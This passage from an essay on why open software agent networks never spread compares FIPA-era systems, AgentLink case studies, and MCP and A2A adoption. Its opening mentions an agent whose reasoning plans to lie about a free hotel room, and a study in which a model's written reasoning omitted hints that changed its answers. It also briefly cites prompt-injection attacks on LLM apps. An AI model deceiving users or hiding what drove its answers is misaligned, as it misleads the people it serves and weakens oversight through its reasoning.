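Wooldridge wrote that nobody yet understood how to attribute beliefs to programs. LLMs offer two possible ways to do this. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader might find the sentence "The hotel is full, but I will say that a room is free." Interpretability researchers also search the numbers inside a model for patterns that show what it represents as true.

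Both methods weaken the fourth step of his argument, although neither is as reliable as a proof. Written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A pattern that indicates a false statement in one test may also not indicate one in another setting or in a new version of the model.

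Even a perfect method would need access that agents on an open network rarely have. The hotel's agent probably runs on a model that the hotel rents, so the hotel cannot inspect the model's internal numbers. The hotel may be able to see some of the written reasoning, but sharing it with customers would reveal the lowest price the hotel would accept. A dishonest hotel could also send made-up, reassuring reasoning instead. The traveller's agent would need an auditor or special hardware to confirm that the reasoning came from the model that wrote the offer.

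The hotel's agent could also be sincere and still mislead the traveller. It may be using an outdated list of rooms, or a false one that the hotel gave it deliberately. In either case the agent believes the room is free, so its message satisfies FIPA's definition of `inform` even though the room is taken. Under a commitment to provide the room, the hotel would owe the traveller a remedy whatever its agent had believed.

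## Why closed agent systems were adopted and open networks were not

Companies that used software agents in the 2000s rarely had to check strangers' promises, because they had chosen every participant. Some of their systems ran for years, while public networks such as Agentcities never got beyond demonstrations. Researchers disagree about why, but they can now use LLM agents to test their explanations.

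### Nine commercial projects

AgentLink, a European Commission programme to coordinate agent research, studied real projects to show companies what agents could do. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) describes nine of these projects.

| Builder and client | What the agents did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Oriented Software, for the UK Ministry of Defence | Simulated how tiredness or caffeine changes soldiers' decisions | The ministry paid for a second phase |
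| Eurobios, for SCA Packaging | Simulated a cardboard-box factory | Warehouse stock fell by over 35% |
| Magenta, for Tankers International | Scheduled oil tankers | Still in testing |
| Whitestein, for a European logistics company | Planned lorry routes and revised them as orders changed | A second, smaller company also bought it |
| NuTech, for Air Liquide America | Planned the production and delivery of industrial gases | The client expected to gain $20 million a year |
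| Acklin, for the insurer Interpolis and two partners | Exchanged data on car accident claims | Three insurers took part |
| Rockwell Automation, for the US Navy | Controlled cooling water in a scale model of a ship's system | 68 agents ran on 23 industrial controllers |
| Combined Systems, a Dutch government research project | Coordinated the response to an imagined poison leak in Rotterdam | Public demonstrations |
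| Almende, for Pfizer, Rabobank and others | Connected callers with someone who could help them | Several companies used it |

These results come largely from interviews with the firms that built the systems. Only the SCA Packaging case includes a measured saving. The company's Edinburgh factory had to choose between a customer that paid well per box and one that paid less but wanted about a fifth of the factory's output. The simulation favoured the customer that paid less, because the other tended to order at short notice on Thursdays, which pushed work into the weekend.

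### Scheduling oil tankers

Tankers International, based in London, operated 46 very large crude carriers, a class of oil tanker. Its schedulers matched ships to cargoes by hand. Mistakes were expensive, and whenever a scheduler left, the company lost years of experience.

The company had originally wanted a website where customers could book space for their cargo. After seeing Magenta's technology, it chose a system for its own schedulers instead. Magenta created an agent for each ship, cargo and port. Some constraints were absolute, for example that a large ship could not enter a small port. The agents could break others, such as the aim of keeping ships from travelling empty, if they had no reasonable alternative. The software recommended a schedule, and the company's staff made the decision.

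The agents used a shared ontology of ships, ports and cargoes, which staff could edit while the system ran, for example when a port improved its facilities. Agreeing on such vocabularies had been a major obstacle on open networks, but here a single company could decide what each term meant.

Magenta estimated that it spent 10,000 person-hours on the second version, and Tankers International spent another 4,000. The developers ignored the existing standards for agent communication and wrote their own languages and protocols. This had no drawback, because no outside agent would ever connect. The system was still in testing when Munroe and colleagues studied it, so the client had no figures on savings, and experienced schedulers still had to learn to trust its advice.

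### Exchanging insurance claims

Acklin's project came closer to an open system because it connected companies with separate computers and private data. When a driver had an accident abroad, insurers in different countries had to use telephone, fax and email to exchange details of the car, the policy and any injuries. Interpolis, a Dutch insurer, took up to six months to settle a claim. A European directive of 2003 then required settlement within three months, with heavy fines for delay.

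Interpolis considered a central database in Brussels, but it would have been very expensive, and insurers could have used it to look up one another's customers and offer them cheaper policies. Acklin instead gave each insurer an agent that answered specific questions. The insurer handling a claim and the insurer that would pay it exchanged information as follows.

1. The handler's agent sends a `request` with the car's licence plate and the number of its green card, the international proof of insurance.
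2. The payer's agent looks for the customer. It replies with an `inform` message that contains the policy number, or with `failure` if it does not know the customer.
3. The handler's agent asks for the file on the accident.
4. The payer's agent finds the file or creates one, and sends back its claim number.

The messages followed a FIPA conversation pattern but travelled by email, because email was the only technology that all the insurers supported. Acklin deliberately kept the agents' intelligence to a minimum, and they could not negotiate. They also had no direct access to an insurer's records. A separate program, written by Interpolis's own IT department, passed on permitted commands and returned the results.

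Interpolis took about a year to approve the project, and its database administrator gave the final approval. A Belgian and a German insurer joined readily. Smaller insurers declined because they handled too few claims to recover the cost. Munroe and colleagues observe that systems like this one were open only in that they involved several organisations. Agents built by outsiders could not take part.

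### How many agent systems reached daily use

In 2012, agent researchers surveyed how their work had been applied. They received 103 nominations through an open call on the field's mailing lists and drew another 99 from the industry papers of the AAMAS conference from 2005 to 2012. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 152 applications from 21 countries remained. Of these, 46 were or had been in operational use, 55 had undergone trials with live data in a company or public body, and 46 were research prototypes. The other five were indirect contributions, such as standards and competitions.

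| Developer | Applications | In operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or governments | 47 | 26 |
| Companies or governments together with universities | 62 | 16 |
| Universities alone | 43 | 4 |

Logistics, manufacturing and telecommunications had the most applications in operational use. In telecommunications, Telecom Italia and Spain's Telefónica ran agent systems in their own networks. Energy and security had many projects but few mature ones. The organisers also followed up eight of the nine AgentLink cases. Four were still running, including Magenta's scheduler and Whitestein's route planner. Three had ended, and the fate of Acklin's system was unknown.

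The sample is not representative. Researchers nominated much of it themselves, and the organisers could confirm the status of only 76% of the applications they counted as operational. But some companies did not regard their products as agent systems. Several researchers nominated the automated bidding in Google's advertising auctions, but Google never answered the organisers' questions. A scientist at SRI, the institute whose research led to Apple's Siri, said none of the components SRI had deployed was a multi-agent system.

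Meanwhile, industry was losing interest in the field. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) reports that only 1–2% of attendees at the AAMAS conference that year came from industry. Even the applications presented there made little use of the field's programming languages and design methods.

### An owner, known partners and an expected saving

Most of the AgentLink systems had a client that paid for the work and decided who could take part. Most clients also expected a benefit they could state in advance, such as avoiding fines or holding less stock. The Dutch crisis project is the clearest exception, since public research money paid for it, and nobody adopted its system when the project ended.

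This pattern does not prove that these features caused the adoption. AgentLink chose projects that would encourage other companies, so its collection includes few failures for comparison. The best comparison is within the insurance project, where a partner they already knew offered the smaller insurers the same agents, and they refused because the savings would have been too small. Known partners were therefore not enough without a financial reason to join. MASFIT, the system for bidding at several Spanish fish markets, also had known partners and working software, but the lack of a satisfactory business model held it up.

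### Five explanations for the missing open networks

According to Petrova and colleagues, open networks were not adopted, mainly because the agents' abilities were too limited. A program in 2001 could follow a script for booking a restaurant table, but in an open network it would constantly meet situations that nobody had scripted. An agent that gives up whenever a hotel words its terms unexpectedly is little more useful to its owner than a web form. Acklin's very simple agents are consistent with this argument, because the insurers had agreed in advance on every question the agents could ask.

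The standards also fitted badly with the web. Companies in 2001 already had websites, firewalls and web programmers, and adopting FIPA's standards meant installing a second infrastructure. Acklin rejected the JADE platform partly because the insurers' networks could not support the way it called programs on other machines. Rockwell's engineers at first gave FIPA's standards low priority because of the memory, computing time and programming effort the standards required. When Rockwell later made its system more compatible, one compromise was to use the standards only for messages to outside systems.

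Joining an open network also brought little reward. The first hotel to join pays the full cost of connecting and finds no customers, while the first customer finds no hotels. Somebody has to subsidise the network until both sides arrive. Petrova and colleagues add that FIPA's agents could agree on a contract but had no built-in way to pay for anything.

Liability and security are also obstacles to open networks. Suppose a traveller's agent hires a booking agent in another country, which hires a third agent to arrange a taxi, and the taxi never comes. Petrova and colleagues point out that the law does not clearly establish who must pay. The traveller also never approved the third agent. Courts had no reason to settle such questions because early agents mostly stayed in laboratories and closed systems, and a cautious company could avoid the risk by staying out of open networks.

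Finally, companies may prefer partners they already know. A manufacturer with five steel suppliers can save money by automating its orders to those five. An agent might find a cheaper sixth supplier, but the manufacturer would have to check its quality, finances and delivery record. If so, open networks failed because few businesses wanted the access to new partners that they offered.

LLM agents can cope with unexpected wording, and their main protocols use ordinary web formats. The first two obstacles are therefore much smaller, but the others largely remain, so the explanations now lead to different predictions.

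| Explanation | What should happen now |
|---|---|
| Agents lacked ability | Companies begin to deal with unfamiliar agents as models improve |
| Standards did not fit the web | MCP and A2A both spread quickly, since both use web formats |
| Joining brought no reward | Companies adopt whatever helps them even if nobody else joins; open trade grows once agents can pay and earn |
| Liability and security were unsettled | Companies keep agents behind their own controls, or use an intermediary that covers losses |
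| Companies preferred known partners | Agents connect existing partners, even after payment and liability are settled |

### Why MCP has spread further than A2A

MCP's official registry listed more than 24,000 servers in August 2026, while searches for public A2A Agent Cards have found only a few hundred. These counts are not fully comparable, because many MCP servers are small programs that people run on their own computers, and companies may have private Agent Cards that searches can't find. But other evidence also suggests that use of A2A is limited. Rijo, who writes about the advertising industry, reported in November 2026 that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. The advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab has built model agents for buying and selling advertising space. They use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries, although A2A was designed for independent parties like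 these buyers and sellers.

The gap in adoption between MCP and A2A favours the explanation based on rewards. A company can connect its own database to its own assistant through MCP and benefit the same day, even if nobody else uses the protocol, whereas an A2A agent that serves outsiders is useful only once outsiders have agents that call it. Neither compatibility with the web nor the models' ability can explain the gap, because both protocols use web formats and work with the same LLMs.

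A hotel may not need an agent to deal with travellers' agents, because it can offer its room search and booking system as MCP tools and leave the reasoning to the traveller's LLM. Booking.com uses its Agent Card to announce an MCP server. If other companies do the same, strangers could do a lot of business without A2A. This would be more like an online shop than the networks researchers imagined, because a tool carries out a request and usually does not bargain.

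A2A may also need more time. Google announced it less than five months after Anthropic released MCP, but version 1.0 appeared only in March 2026. FIPA, a Swiss organisation, worked on its standards for nine years before it closed, so it is too early to treat A2A's low numbers as final.

### Announced support and actual traffic

A2A began with more than 50 partners, and over 150 organisations now back it. According to A2A Protocol's August 2026 announcement, the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for A2A, and it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect work across their products.

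These statements describe different things, since an organisation may endorse a standard, sell software that supports it, run an agent that uses it, let that agent deal with a partner's agent, or let it deal with a stranger's. The announcement gives no count of tasks, either in total or between agents with separate owners. Petrova and colleagues similarly note that press releases, which they use as evidence, cannot show how quickly people are adopting a technology.

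The protocol's move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 shows that its supporters want it to last. The foundation admitted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project, and according to the announcement, no single company will control it. This may reassure a company that worries about depending on Google. But FIPA was also a neutral body with large companies as members, and its standards did not come into wide public use.

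Companies may also back a protocol for reasons that have little to do with present demand. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that organisations were in a "land grab" to establish their own protocols. Three of these share the abbreviation ACP: one from IBM for communication between agents, one that connects coding agents to programmers' editing software, and one from OpenAI and Stripe for shopping. Another proposal would move agents' messages off HTTP, the web's standard protocol, and that would risk repeating one of FIPA's problems.

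*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives more detail on how companies use agents. It includes 20 case studies, based on interviews, in fields such as business operations, software maintenance and scientific research. Fourteen of the systems were in full production and six were in final trials. Five served a company's own staff, and fifteen served other businesses. But those businesses were known partners of the supplier, and the figures do not show whether any of the agents dealt with another company's agent.

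The cloud data company Eon has a partly open system. According to its account for the Agentic AI Foundation, about twenty of its assistant's specialist agents run inside one program and do not need A2A. Eon could have written its own connections for the agents it had moved elsewhere, but it chose A2A because customers might want to add their own agents, whose code Eon would never see. To add one, an administrator enters its web address and login details, and Eon's software reads the agent's Agent Card. The assistant can then send the agent questions without any new programming.

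Eon's arrangement is open in that it accepts unfamiliar software, but a person decides which agents may join, and both companies already have a contract. Acklin's insurers had similar control over membership, although they could not add an agent from elsewhere. A2A has made it easier to connect with a partner's agent, which fits the explanation based on web standards but does not show that companies want to deal with strangers.

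### What payment networks change

If agents failed to trade because they could not pay, recent payment schemes should help. Petrova and colleagues describe three, all from 2025:

- **Mastercard Agent Pay**, announced in April, is meant for subscriptions to agents' services and for small, repeated payments.
- **The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, announced by Stripe and OpenAI in September, builds Stripe's payment system into an agent's work. Its specification is public.
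- **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol**, announced in October with the internet company Cloudflare, gives each agent its own payment credentials. The card network enforces limits on how much the agent may spend and at which kinds of business.

Under Visa's scheme, a traveller could let an agent spend up to $750, and only on hotels. Even if a dishonest seller manipulated the agent, the network could refuse a payment outside those limits. This protection matters because LLMs are open to attacks that older agents did not face. In 2023, researchers used a method called HouYi to attack 36 real LLM applications with hidden instructions and succeeded against 31.

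Such schemes also ease the problem of liability. Card networks have long had rules for disputed charges, and they deal with banks and shops that have signed contracts. A traveller and a hotel can trade without knowing each other because each has a relationship with the network. In Compranet and the fish markets, a powerful organisation also admitted the participants and enforced the rules.

Card payments do not cover everything an open network needs. Petrova and colleagues note that an agent may also have to pay tiny amounts for a search, a tool or a few seconds of another agent's work, and that conventional payment systems are too expensive for such small payments. The schemes also do not pay anyone to maintain a public directory. The three announcements are evidence of what payment companies expect to sell, not of how much agents already buy.

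Better agents and better web standards have both arrived, yet the best-documented uses still involve a single company or known partners. So far, this suggests that these improvements are not enough on their own to create open networks. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because companies would be cautious at this stage under any of them. The payment schemes may help. If companies start to deal with unfamiliar agents once a card network covers part of the risk, then money and liability were the main obstacles. If they use the schemes only with their existing suppliers, they probably never wanted an open network. Counting the paid tasks between agents whose owners had no earlier contract would be a useful test.

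### Are developers reinventing multi-agent systems?

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for what researchers already called agents, and he thinks much of the current excitement rests on ignorance of earlier work. By the mid-1990s, researchers had defined an agent as a program that acts independently, responds to its surroundings, pursues goals and interacts with others. In Botti's account, everything from a thermostat to a robot follows the same cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting, and an LLM is one more technique for the deciding step.

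Botti's complaint is about more than names, because the older field also developed message standards, negotiation methods, virtual organisations and models of trust. He writes that by 2010 researchers had "actively studied and partially solved" the problems of coordinating many agents. He wants developers to combine this work with LLMs so that they do not spend years rediscovering it.

Petrova and colleagues see a sharper break, because LLM agents no longer depend on meanings that people have written down in advance. When a model can read a hotel's ordinary web page, the rest of the system has to provide different things. They also regard the simplicity of MCP and A2A as a response to the failures of FIPA and the Semantic Web. If they are right, the designers of these protocols had good reasons to reject parts of the older approach. They agree with the other side, however, that identity,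 discovery, payment and reputation have remained problems through every generation of agents.

The commercial record gives each side some support. Many of the AgentLink developers avoided the field's communication standards, which suggests that today's developers lose little by doing without FIPA's message language. Dedicated agent platforms were more widely adopted. Of the 30 operational systems in the 2012 survey whose developers gave this information, 24 used one. Even then, the word "agent" could put customers off. Almende found that clients who heard too much about autonomy began to fear that the system would be unpredictable.

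Botti's warning is most convincing where developers repeat a known mistake. Eon's assistant must send another agent the identity of the person asking, because an employee's role affects which data they may see. A2A has no standard field for this, so Eon put the identity inside the label that groups messages into a conversation. Its engineers note that this works because they own both agents. An outside agent would treat the label only as a conversation identifier. KQML's users also filled gaps in their standard with private conventions, and as a result their systems often could not work together.
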